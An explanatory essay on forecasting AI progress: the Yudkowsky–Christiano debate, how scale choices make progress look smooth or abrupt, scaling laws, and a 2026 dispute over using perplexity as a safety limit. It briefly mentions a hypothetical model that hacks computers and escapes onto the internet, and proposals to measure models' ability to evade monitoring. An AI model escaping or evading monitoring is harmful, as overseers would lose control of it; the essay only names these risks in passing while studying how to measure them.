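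Yudkowsky also believed that DeepMind had worked hard on this problem and that a small outside team had beaten it anyway, but Christiano doubted that anyone had tuned MuZero to learn from so little play. He said that if DeepMind had made a serious attempt in 2020 and failed, he would have given a new project of similar size only a 10–20% chance of big progress.

The paper gives some support to Christiano's view that the advance was readily available. EfficientZero combined MuZero's method of searching ahead with training to predict what comes next, which Ye and colleagues acknowledge was quite similar to a technique in SPR. When they removed the prediction training, the average score fell from 1.94 to 0.88. Beth Barnes, another participant, thought the idea "super obvious" and wondered why DeepMind had not already tried it. Her remark also helps Yudkowsky, since it suggests that a rich laboratory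 can leave an obvious improvement untried for years.

They disagreed most about how much the task mattered. Yudkowsky saw EfficientZero as part of the main line of research toward AGI. Christiano thought that learning Atari games in two hours had almost no economic value, and that research close to transformative AI would attract at least a thousand times more effort. He therefore expected few big jumps in that research, whatever happened in Atari. Richard Ngo, another participant, objected that DeepMind itself seemed to regard Atari and learning from little data as steps toward AGI. If so, a company aiming at AGI had neglected one of those steps. Christiano answered that DeepMind had published only two blog posts about Atari in four years.

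Yudkowsky pointed out that if Atari was too unprofitable to count against Christiano, many of the smooth benchmark trends that seemed to favor Christiano shouldn't count either, because most of those tasks weren't highly profitable. Christiano replied only that most things people work on a lot improve gradually.

He said he would have been seriously surprised if EfficientZero's method had turned out to be a crucial ingredient in making robots work. More generally, he said that big applications of AI coming from clever ideas in uncrowded fields would challenge his view, as long as the two of them first put numbers on "big" and "crowded", which they had not done for Go or Atari.

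## How can the same progress look smooth on one metric and abrupt on another?

Christiano used the same published results to estimate how far Go programs were ahead of the earlier trend, and got about five years when he measured in stones and eleven years, before corrections, when he measured in Elo points. Analysts can get such different answers largely because of simple arithmetic, and they still could if they were all honest and every score were exact.

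### Stretching the scale

Suppose a program's record scores are s₁ < s₂ < ... < sₙ, reached in years t₁ < t₂ < ... < tₙ. An analyst can relabel the scores, keeping them in the same order, so that the graph becomes a straight line or jumps wherever the analyst likes.

If the scores sᵢ rise over times tᵢ, replacing each score with its time produces a straight line, because the graph then plots tᵢ against tᵢ. The replacement keeps the results in the same order because both lists rise.

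For a jump after year tₖ, add 1,000 to every label later than tₖ. The order still stays the same.

If we replace each score with its rank, scores of 2, 3, 4, 40 and 41 in five successive years become 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the leap in the fourth year disappears. Any rising series can be rescaled to look smooth or to contain a jump, so the claim that progress was smooth, or that it jumped, on *some* metric carries no information.

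A smooth line becomes informative when the analyst has less freedom to choose how scores are relabeled. The relabeling above assigns no value to a score that nobody has reached yet, so it cannot be used to forecast, while a rule such as the logarithm can. The analyst also has less freedom when one rule must fit several series. If one laboratory's models score 10, 20 and 40 in successive years and another's score 10, 30 and 40, no order-preserving rule straightens both, because 20 and 30 would both have to map to the midpoint between the new values for 10 and 40.

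In practice analysts choose from a short list of rules, but even these can give very different pictures. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which predicts a model's missing benchmark scores from the ones it already has, tries logarithms, square roots, logits and ranks on the same data. The logit of a percentage score *s* is ln(*s* / (100 − *s*)), which spreads out the scores near 0 and 100. Seven invented scores show the effect:

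| Year | Score (%) | Gain in points | Logit | Gain in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | | −6.9 | |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 | −4.6 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 10 | 9 | −2.2 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 50 | 40 | 0 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 90 | 40 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 99 | 9 | 4.6 | 2.4 |
| 7 | 99.9 | 0.9 | 6.9 | 2.3 |

Progress measured in percentages is slow at first, fast in the middle and slow again at the end, while the same progress measured in logits is almost perfectly steady. Someone who wants to know how many more questions the model gets right should look at the percentages, but someone who worries about errors may prefer the logits, since the last step removes nine of every ten remaining mistakes.

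Ranks go further and remove every jump from a series of records. If each year's model beats the previous one, their ranks are 1, 2, 3 and so on, which is the straight-line relabeling from the proof. Ranks are still sensible for comparing models on one benchmark.

The logit of a 0% score is negative infinity, so analysts first raise such scores slightly. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which constructs a price index for AI services, raises them by 0.1 percentage points. A rise from 0% to 1% on a benchmark is then a gain of 2.3 logits, but it would be 4.6 if the adjustment were 0.01 points. The size of the first gain on a hard benchmark therefore depends on a constant chosen for convenience.

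### Ordinal and interval scales

Measurement theory has names for these degrees of freedom. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946) classified scales by how much one can change the numbers without losing what they represent.

An *ordinal* scale records only order, so any order-preserving change is harmless. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals. On an *interval* scale, equal differences stand for equal amounts, and the only harmless changes have the form *ax* + *b* (with *a* positive), as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. A *ratio* scale, such as length, also has a true zero, so the only harmless change is multiplying by a positive constant.

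Calling progress smooth or a jump means comparing the sizes of differences, which an ordinal scale doesn't define. A discontinuity is usually measured in years of progress at the earlier rate, which is one difference divided by another. On an interval scale such as temperature, converting Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies every difference by the same constant, so the number of years stays the same. Converting percentages to logits stretches some differences more than others, so the number of years changes.

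It is hard to show that a measure of AI ability has equal intervals. A scale for AI systems could represent the relation "is at least as capable as", an example from Perrier's *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). That relation alone determines only how systems rank, not how far apart they are.

Researchers get intervals by making additional assumptions. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues gave each of 179 models a capability C and each of 38 benchmarks a difficulty D and a slope α. They assumed that a model's score is an S-shaped function, or *sigmoid*, of α(C − D), and looked for the values that best fit the known scores. The equal intervals come from this assumed curve. The fit doesn't determine the scale's zero or unit, which Stevens allows researchers to choose freely on an interval scale. In its public version of the scale,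 the research group Epoch AI chose them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Ho and colleagues also compared their capability scale with time horizons, which measure how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete at a given success rate. Each extra unit of capability corresponded to a time horizon about 40 times as long. The best models had gained about 0.55 units a year, so progress was a straight line on the capability scale while time horizons grew more than sevenfold each year.

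### Twenty steps in a row

All-or-nothing scoring can make steady progress look abrupt. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each succeeds with probability *p* independently of the others, and one mistake ruins the result. The whole task then succeeds with probability *p*²⁰:

| Success at each step | Success at the whole task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Raising *p* from 80% to 81% adds 0.3 percentage points to the success rate for the whole task, but raising it from 98% to 99% adds 15.

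In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) describe an exercise of ten simple additions that counts as correct only if all ten are right. A model that gets 90% of additions right would pass about 35% of such exercises. They call this "amalgamation" and argue that it leads people to underestimate a model, since the arithmetic is no harder than before. That is right if the question is whether the model can add, but an employer who needs ten correct figures on a payslip still has a system that fails about two times out of three.

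How sudden the rise looks also depends on the horizontal axis. Success rises more steeply on longer tasks when plotted against *p*. A 20-step task goes from 10% to 90% success as *p* climbs from 89.1% to 99.5%, and a 100-step task does so between 97.7% and 99.9%. But if the axis is time and the error rate per step halves every year, both tasks take about 4.4 years to go from 10% to 90%, and the longer one does so a little over two years later. This is because the success rate is close to exp(−*ke*) for *k* steps and a small error rate *e*. A task with five times as many steps needs one fifth of the error rate to reach the same success rate, which takes 2.3 more halvings, so its curve has almost the same shape.

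The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and never corrected. If a system either understands a problem and gets every step right, or misunderstands it and gets every step wrong, it completes the whole task with probability *p*, so its success on the task rises no more abruptly than its success on a single step. If it catches and repairs half its mistakes, a *p* of 90% is effectively 95%, and success on the 20-step task roughly triples. Experiments are needed to determine whether this arithmetic explains the sudden abilities that people have reported in language models.

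### Averages of sudden changes

Averaging can make abrupt changes look smooth. Suppose AI fails each of 1,000 tasks until a certain day and always passes it afterward, and those days are spread evenly over ten years. The average score rises by 10 percentage points a year, and each task adds only 0.1 points.

This line is a good guide to how many tasks AI will master next year, but not to which ones. Once AI has mastered 400 tasks, it will master about 100 of the other 600 within a year, so an unsolved task picked at random has a one-in-six chance of being mastered in that time. But people who worry about AI breaking into banks did not pick that task at random, and it may be among the last that AI masters.

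Gwern suspected in 2021 that perplexity averages over hundreds or thousands of "stacked sigmoids". Each skill would have its own plateau and breakthrough, but the average would fall smoothly.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues, in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), worked out how this could produce a scaling law. They assume that predicting text takes a great many separate skills, each of which a model has either learned or not. The *k*-th most common skill matters for a share of the text proportional to k^−(α+1), and models learn the common skills first. After *n* skills, the avoidable part of the loss is proportional to the share of text that needs a skill the model still lacks. Adding up those shares from *n* + 1 onward gives approximately

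avoidable loss ∝ n^−α

which is a smooth power law, although every skill arrived all at once. With α = 0.4, learning ten times as many skills divides the avoidable loss by about 2.5.

They then built a case where the assumptions hold, training a small neural network on 500 subtasks. Each subtask was to determine whether three particular bits in a string of 100 contained an odd or even number of ones. Some subtasks came up far more often than others, following a power law. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at a different time for each, while the average loss fell smoothly.

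The results were less clear for real language, where Michaud and colleagues tested a family of language models on about 10 million tokens. For some tokens the loss dropped suddenly at one model size, but for most it improved at several sizes. This could be because most tokens draw on several skills, or because skills improve gradually. The average curve is consistent with both explanations. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares the theory with a "Domino" model, in which skills are learned one after another. Both predict the same power law for how loss falls with network size, but they differ on how it falls with training time.

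Gwern also used "stacked sigmoids" for a larger pattern in which successive methods each take off and then level out. In Go, the older search programs had stagnated before AlphaGo introduced a new method. A few large curves do not average out as thousands of small ones do, so progress stays smooth only if each new method arrives by the time the previous one levels out. A new method can also arrive when forecasters expect a plateau. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) describes how a Wharton team fitted curves to METR's data on AI capabilities early that year and predicted a slowdown, but the next model released did not fit the prediction.

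### World output as an average

Yudkowsky gave world GDP as an example of a smooth total, since it sums so many activities that a leap in one hardly shows. John Wentworth points out in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (2021) that the weights in the total also change. His hypothetical economy produces three units of apples and three of brass, all priced at $1 a unit. A new technique then cuts the price of brass to 10 cents a unit, and brass output rises to 15 units.

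Output has tripled at the old prices, from $6 to $18, but has grown only 36% at the new prices, from $3.30 to $4.50. As the technique improves, brass gets cheaper and so counts for less in output measured at the new prices. Wentworth concludes that growth measured at recent prices mostly reflects the goods that technology changed least, and that GDP could therefore look smooth even after a huge jump in AI.

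Statisticians know about this problem, and since 1996 the official US figures have linked together short-term changes, each calculated with prices from neighboring years. For the apples and brass, the geometric mean of the two answers is a growth factor of about 2.02. So the boom shows up at first, and brass's weight in the index falls only later.

In a comment on *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, one reader defended giving goods less weight as they become cheaper, since people often don't want much more of a good that has become extremely cheap. The same commenter noted that prices reveal only the order of people's preferences. In Stevens's terms, they give an ordinal scale of well-being, which cannot show how much better life has become since 1960. Wentworth mostly agreed with the mathematics but answered that he wasn't trying to forecast well-being.

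The choice of prices affects Christiano's prediction about how quickly world output will double. In Wentworth's example, output more than doubles in a year at the old prices but does not come close to doubling at the new ones.

### When the parts move together

Averages stay smooth only if their parts change at different times. Suppose the next model has an even chance of passing each of 1,000 tasks. If the outcomes are independent, the share it passes will typically be within 1.6 points of 50%. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of just 0.1, the typical deviation is 16 points. Adding more tasks barely reduces this deviation, because the variance of an average of *n* outcomes, (σ²/n)(1 + (n − 1)ρ), approaches ρσ² as *n* grows. Here σ² is the variance of one outcome and ρ is the correlation between any two.

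AI benchmarks have a lot in common. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* gets its best predictions when it describes each model's results with two underlying numbers. Having this much in common does not by itself make scores jump, because if a shared ability rises steadily, models solve easy tasks before hard ones and the average rises smoothly. The average jumps when the shared ability itself changes suddenly, for example because a new training method helps with hundreds of tasks at once.

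Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are the closest recent case. Ho and colleagues estimated that frontier progress sped up from 0.35 to 0.69 capability units a year in April 2024. A forecast made that September would have been slightly too low, and they think reasoning models are the likely reason. But the estimated acceleration began months before the first reasoning model, and their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none. If reasoning models were the cause, they increased the rate of progress without producing a sudden jump in capability.

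### Models arrive one at a time

Even if the underlying ability rises smoothly, the public sees it rise in steps because companies release models at intervals, and longer intervals produce larger steps. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 led Epoch's capability index for about a year, until February 2024. The lead then changed hands 17 times, and the median leader lasted about seven weeks. If ability rose by a steady 0.55 capability units a year, annual releases would produce steps of 0.55 units, and releases every seven weeks would produce steps of about 0.07.

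Many people were less impressed by the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 than by the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but Ho and colleagues estimate that the move to GPT-5 was larger, at about 1.0 units compared with 0.6. They suggest that it seemed smaller because people had already seen much of the improvement in the models released in between, but warn that their data on the early models are sparse. By their estimates, a user who went straight from GPT-4 to GPT-5 saw a single gain of 0.99 units, while a user who also tried GPT-4o, o1 and o3 saw four gains, the largest of them 0.50.

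A finite list of releases can't be mathematically continuous, so a claim that progress is continuous should specify a scale, such as the largest step that still counts as smooth and the period over which it occurs. AlphaGo Zero improved gradually from hour to hour during training, but it was a leap for anyone who tracked progress in Go from year to year.

### Scales with less freedom

One way to limit the freedom to choose a scale is to fix a task and measure how much money, time or computing power an AI system needs to do it. These are ratio scales, so nobody can stretch one part of them and squeeze another. This approach only requires ranking systems by capability. Any change to the capability scale that preserves the ranking leaves the same systems able to do the task, so the same one still needs the least money, time or computing power. Similarly, the capability scale in *The Price of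 Intelligence* has an arbitrary zero and unit, but neither affects the price index. Yudkowsky and Christiano fixed the task in this way with EfficientZero, counting the data a system needs to reach a given score.

Even with a fixed unit, the pattern depends on whether change is measured as a difference or a ratio. If the cost of a task falls from $1,000 to $100 and then to $10, the first drop is ten times the second in dollars, but the two are equal as ratios. Estimates in a fixed unit can also be imprecise. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability falls about sixfold a year, but their results range from no reduction to a factor of 50.

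The other way is to check the scale against a prediction. Stevens suggested asking how far one can transform the values before the scale no longer serves its purpose. Elo ratings do well on this test because their purpose is to predict results. A given rating lead should produce the same expected score anywhere on the scale, and squaring all the ratings would break that rule.

The capability scale also predicts a separate measure: it accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of models' time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. But there is less reason to treat its intervals as equal than there is for Elo. When Ho and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, it predicted benchmark scores equally well, so we can't tell from the scores which curve spaces the models correctly.

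## Does a smooth curve show what an AI system will be able to do?

Forecasters can extend a curve correctly and still be wrong about what it means for AI. Yudkowsky's example was Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, whose 1988 book *Mind Children* forecast the price of computing power. Moravec estimated that matching the human brain would take about 10 trillion operations a second. He wrote that if hardware kept improving at its usual rate, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

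In November 2021 Yudkowsky said that Moravec had forecast the hardware correctly, but that points on such a curve were "entirely unanchored from AGI". Nobody knew how much computing power human-level AI would need, or when anyone would learn how to use it.

How far off Moravec was depends on which of his dates is used. In an essay that December, Yudkowsky presented him as predicting human-level AI in about 2010, a prediction that had plainly failed. But in the book, 2010 is the date for the hardware, in a machine that few laboratories could afford. The book also says that robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years, or by 2038. If that is the forecast, it was still open in 2021. Moravec's curve shows the price of the hardware falling 10,000-fold between 2010 and 2030, but it gives no reason to prefer any particular date for human-level AI.

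### The argument over GPT-3

The same problem came up with language models in the comments under Yudkowsky and Christiano's first published conversation. Matthew Barnett posted a graph of the best perplexity that models had reached on the Penn Treebank, a text collection whose newspaper articles researchers have long used as a test. GPT-3 fell below the trend. Barnett estimated that ordinary progress would have taken one or two more years to reach the same result, and he called this a discontinuity, "but not a very shocking one". One or two years is far less than the ten that AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity. Barnett suggested that people had been so impressed because OpenAI was good at marketing, though he soon retracted the word "marketing".

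Gwern replied that OpenAI had hardly marketed GPT-3. It had posted a paper, and much of the early reaction was disappointment. In his view, GPT-3 mattered because it showed that scaling trends had continued when many people expected them to stop, and because it had abilities that nobody had predicted. He gave his examples in bits per character, a measure related to loss that counts the bits needed to encode each character of text. He wrote that the scores alone don't make it obvious that a model at 0.80 is useful, while one at 0.90 is largely useless and one at 0.95 is a joke.

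He then invented an interview with a forecaster who extends the perplexity line. The interviewer asks at what score a model could hack computers and escape onto the internet, when models will solve well-known benchmarks, which abilities will come next, and how much money another improvement of 0.01 would bring in. The forecaster can't answer these questions, but can say where the line will go and what the computing power will cost. When the interviewer asks why this is the right metric, the forecaster admits that "we chose BPC [bits per character] post hoc out of a few thousand metrics" after seeing that models with better scores were better models.

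The charge that the metrics were chosen post hoc is only partly fair. Frederick Jelinek and colleagues introduced perplexity for speech recognition in 1977, so nobody devised it to make GPT-3 look normal. One commenter defended it as a graded version of Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation. But the same commenter conceded that people started to care about the numbers only around the time of the first GPT models. Christiano's Go graph had the same weakness.

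Gwern also asked for someone who had said in 2018 that a model of GPT-2's size would behave as GPT-2 did, and that one ten times larger could learn a task from a few examples. Barnett named nobody. He replied that this was a much more specific question than whether language models would reach GPT-3's measured level of performance, and that his point had been only about measured performance. Both could be right, since a forecaster might have predicted GPT-3's perplexity closely without knowing what the model would be able to do.

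Barnett had a better reply, which was that researchers study the link between perplexity and performance on tasks. He expected few sharp bends in it, though he said arithmetic might be an exception. He cited Google's paper on its chatbot Meena, in which human raters judged whether each reply made sense and was specific to the conversation. The ratings rose almost in a straight line as perplexity fell, so someone who knew a new version's perplexity could have estimated its ratings. However, the study compared versions of a single chatbot, and writing a sensible reply is close to the task of predicting one, so the study is much weaker evidence about skills such as breaking into computers.

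Christiano thought Gwern was attacking a position hardly anyone held, because people usually extrapolate performance on the tasks they care about instead of perplexity. He was also willing to forecast revenue. Another commenter pointed out that revenue from language models would have stayed at zero for years and then started to rise shortly after GPT-3. To predict this from perplexity on the Penn Treebank, you would have to know in advance what perplexity makes a model worth paying for. Barnett said every new product goes from no revenue to some, and that he expected a smooth curve afterward. The commenter agreed about GPT-3, but found the points where trends start and stop more informative than the smooth stretches between them.

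Edouard Harris was more worried about the size of the steps between model sizes. Even if a skill improves continuously as models grow, developers make models in discrete sizes, and a single step can move performance halfway up the curve. He said this had happened with GPT-3 and arithmetic. Harris also noted that a method for predicting abilities from scale would be extremely valuable, and inferred from the absence of such predictions that they were too hard to make. The one partial exception he allowed was OpenAI's heavy bet that bigger models would be more capable overall, which had proved right.

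The commenter who defended perplexity claimed no more than that. People could infer from Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, that computing would keep producing surprises. They could plan for that without knowing what the surprises would be or when a particular one, such as the iPhone, would arrive.

### What a scaling law predicts

Barnett's graph had dates on its horizontal axis. Loss follows a more regular curve when researchers plot it against the resources that go into a model. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, and colleagues published influential scaling laws of this kind in 2020. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a revised formula:

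loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Here *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

DeepMind's model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25, or 1.99. Chinchilla, a later model, took a similar amount of computing power to train but had only 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. Its loss by the formula is 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94 (the parts are rounded). A developer can use the formula before training to decide how to divide computing power between model size and data.

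The formula doesn't predict dates, which depend on how much money developers spend and how quickly their methods improve. It applies to models similar to those used to fit it, on similar text, and has no term for any particular ability. Chinchilla answered 67.5% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60% for Gopher. Nobody could have predicted this gain from the 0.05 difference in loss without first seeing how other models' scores varied with their losses.

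Small differences in loss could also matter more as models approach the floor, and by this formula Chinchilla was within 0.25 of it. If an important skill affects only one token in a million, learning it will barely change the average, as in the earlier example where skills arrive all at once but the curve stays smooth. The formula would fit just as well even if the abilities people care about most depended on the last hundredth of the loss, which they could.

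### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes two forecasts that the company made before it knew the results. One was of GPT-4's final loss on a body of OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data. OpenAI made this forecast shortly after training began by fitting a scaling law to smaller models, each using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. The forecast closely matched the result.

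The other forecast concerned a task, solving the 164 short Python programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, it predicted how often GPT-4 would solve the problems in each group. The report shows an accurate prediction for the third-easiest group and describes the predictions for the other groups as almost as good. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

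This is a success for forecasting in advance, and it answers part of Gwern's challenge. But OpenAI made the coding forecast by extrapolating coding results, as Christiano had recommended, rather than deriving it from loss. The method also needed small models that could already do the task occasionally. OpenAI could not estimate success rates close to zero, so it limited the fit to problems that every model solved at least once in many attempts. This leaves a forecaster with no data on an ability that no small model has shown.

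The GPT-4 Technical Report said that some abilities remained hard to predict. In one test, models had to judge whether a bet had been wise, regardless of whether it paid off. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

### From loss to test scores

Part of the difficulty is that loss and test scores depend on different information. Suppose a model gives a probability of 30% to the right answer on a four-option question. Its loss on that answer is −ln 0.3, or about 1.2. The model picks the right answer if the wrong options get 25%, 25% and 20%, but a wrong one if they get 40%, 20% and 10%, even though the loss is the same in both cases. Such differences partly cancel out over many questions and tasks, so loss is a better guide to an average over dozens of benchmarks than to any one of them.

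Test scores also depend on how closely the training text resembles the test. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) compares word frequencies in training data with those in standard benchmarks, and finds that models score higher when the two match more closely. Where the match was similar, larger training sets still gave better results. Word overlap therefore explains some of the success in predicting benchmark scores. A forecaster who finds a reliable link between loss and scores on familiar tests should trust it less for a task unlike anything in the training text.

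### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity as a yardstick

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a metric for comparing AI developers and setting shared safety standards. He sees modern AI mainly as a way of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a very good predictor of data, so he thinks developers should track progress in prediction. Under his proposal, they would agree on limits and cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a set milestone. A week later, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also asked laboratories to agree on limits, with safeguards before each step up, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

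Pachocki published figures that OpenAI had previously kept private. They apply to *base models*, which have finished pretraining (learning to predict text) but not the later stages. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) explains that OpenAI measures them on internal code that it keeps out of the training data. The main values appear in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last two columns convert them into perplexity and into the probability that a model typically gives to the correct token (the geometric mean):

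| Point on the curve | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

A rise from 40% to 47% gives no indication that a model will start solving open problems in mathematics. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's reaction that nobody on Earth had predicted "which capabilities would fall where on this y-axis". Yudkowsky had made the same objection five years earlier, and the new data support it. Pachocki has now named a range in advance, which is better than drawing the line afterward. But "transformative" could describe almost any impressive result, so his forecast will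 be hard to score unless he also names the abilities.

### A smooth metric that stopped being smooth

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. This does not fit what both sides assumed in 2021, that loss changes smoothly while abilities change in jumps.

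At the later rate, loss falls by about 0.117 in nine months. The same drop would have taken 5.3 years at the old rate, so by mid-November OpenAI was about four and a half years ahead of its earlier trend. That lead is larger than Barnett's estimate for GPT-3 but less than half of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. If the new rate continued, the lead would pass ten years in the autumn of 2027.

The earlier part of the curve is just as poor a guide to abilities. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4 on this metric, although it came out almost three years later. By his account, nearly all of OpenAI's progress over that period came from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models, so the loss showed very little of it.

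The bend has several possible causes. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then caught up. Greg Brockman had described the model of about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If gw is right, the slow period was the anomaly, and using it as the baseline exaggerates the jump. The same problem arose with AlphaGo, because earlier Go programs had fallen behind their own trend.

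Measurement could also explain part of the bend. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that its set of test code is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same plot with training computation on the horizontal axis. Scaling laws hold on that kind of axis, and a bend against time could become a fairly straight line there if OpenAI simply began using much more computing power.

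### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic answered on 4 December with Jared Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which included the company's own loss curve. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objected to basing a limit on it. Loss does not reflect *reinforcement learning*, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good outputs and teach it skills such as writing code and solving science problems.

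Kaplan compared loss with a capability index that Anthropic uses internally. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the index. GPT-4.5 scores 10 points higher than GPT-4o with a loss 0.028 lower, which gives a rough idea of how much loss alone might contribute. At that rate, o3's 0.002 lower loss would account for less than one point of its lead. Most of the rest presumably comes from reinforcement learning, as Lorica also concludes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with nearly equal losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140.

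The comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3 is more damaging, because GPT-4.5 has the better loss but is less capable. Taking logarithms or otherwise stretching the loss scale can't fix this, because the models would still be in the wrong order. When models differ in their later training, no fixed function converts loss into ability.

A forecaster can do better by using a model's release date as well as its loss. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its release date and its base model's loss, which together accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the rate for the best open models, which improved by 13.3 points a year.

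If that carried over to the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Two years under a fixed limit would add nearly 14 points, slightly more than one normal year does. Ivanov is unsure it would carry over, especially if a limit left later training as the only way to improve. His models also come from a period without a limit, when developers could split their effort between the two stages as they liked. Kaplan expects a limit to change that split by pushing laboratories toward reinforcement learning, which Anthropic warns "may be a more dangerous path".

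A limit would also give developers a reason to make their loss look worse. Kaplan argues that they could change the measured loss by altering the training mix or the test format. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, however capable it was. And because every company measures loss on its own code, nobody can compare the values directly. According to oaoage, Kaplan thinks only the slopes are comparable, though even this assumes that different bodies of code respond similarly to better models.

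Kaplan proposed tracking several things together, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The Rupture Brief adds that he raised the idea of outside evaluators working inside the companies, which neither of OpenAI's essays did. Measuring these abilities directly avoids having to guess which loss they correspond to. But forecasters can still have nothing to extrapolate until smaller models can do some of the task, as OpenAI found with HumanEval.

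## Are sudden abilities in language models produced by the choice of metric?

In 2021, Edouard Harris had one example of a sudden ability, GPT-3's arithmetic. A year later there were dozens, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected cases from several families of models. An *emergent ability* is one where performance is near zero in smaller models and rises sharply in larger ones. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did so until they reached 68 billion.

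In one case the flat part of the curve misled experts. In the Word in Context benchmark, models judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with much the same design and about eight times the computing power.

### Measuring how sudden an improvement is

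Many of the examples come from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from 450 contributors, introduced in *Beyond the Imitation Game* (Srivastava et al., 2022). Two members of Wei's team sorted 210 of its tasks by hand and judged 67 to be emergent and 58 to improve smoothly. No model beat chance on another 45. The remaining 40 fit none of these groups, mostly because models beat chance but larger ones did no better than smaller ones.

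Wei and colleagues saw no clear pattern in which tasks were emergent, but Srivastava and colleagues found that tasks with gradual improvement often depended on knowledge or memorization, while tasks with sudden improvement often had several steps or "brittle metrics".

Sorting curves by eye leaves room for disagreement. Wei's team listed a task about the periodic table as smooth, and a later paper used the same task as its example of a published emergent ability. BIG-bench also has a formula for suddenness, called *breakthroughness*:

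breakthroughness = (highest score − lowest score) / √(median of the squared steps)

A step is the change in score from one model to the next larger one. If nearly all the improvement comes in one step, the median step stays small and the result is large. A companion measure, *linearity*, uses the mean instead of the median, so a single large step lowers it.

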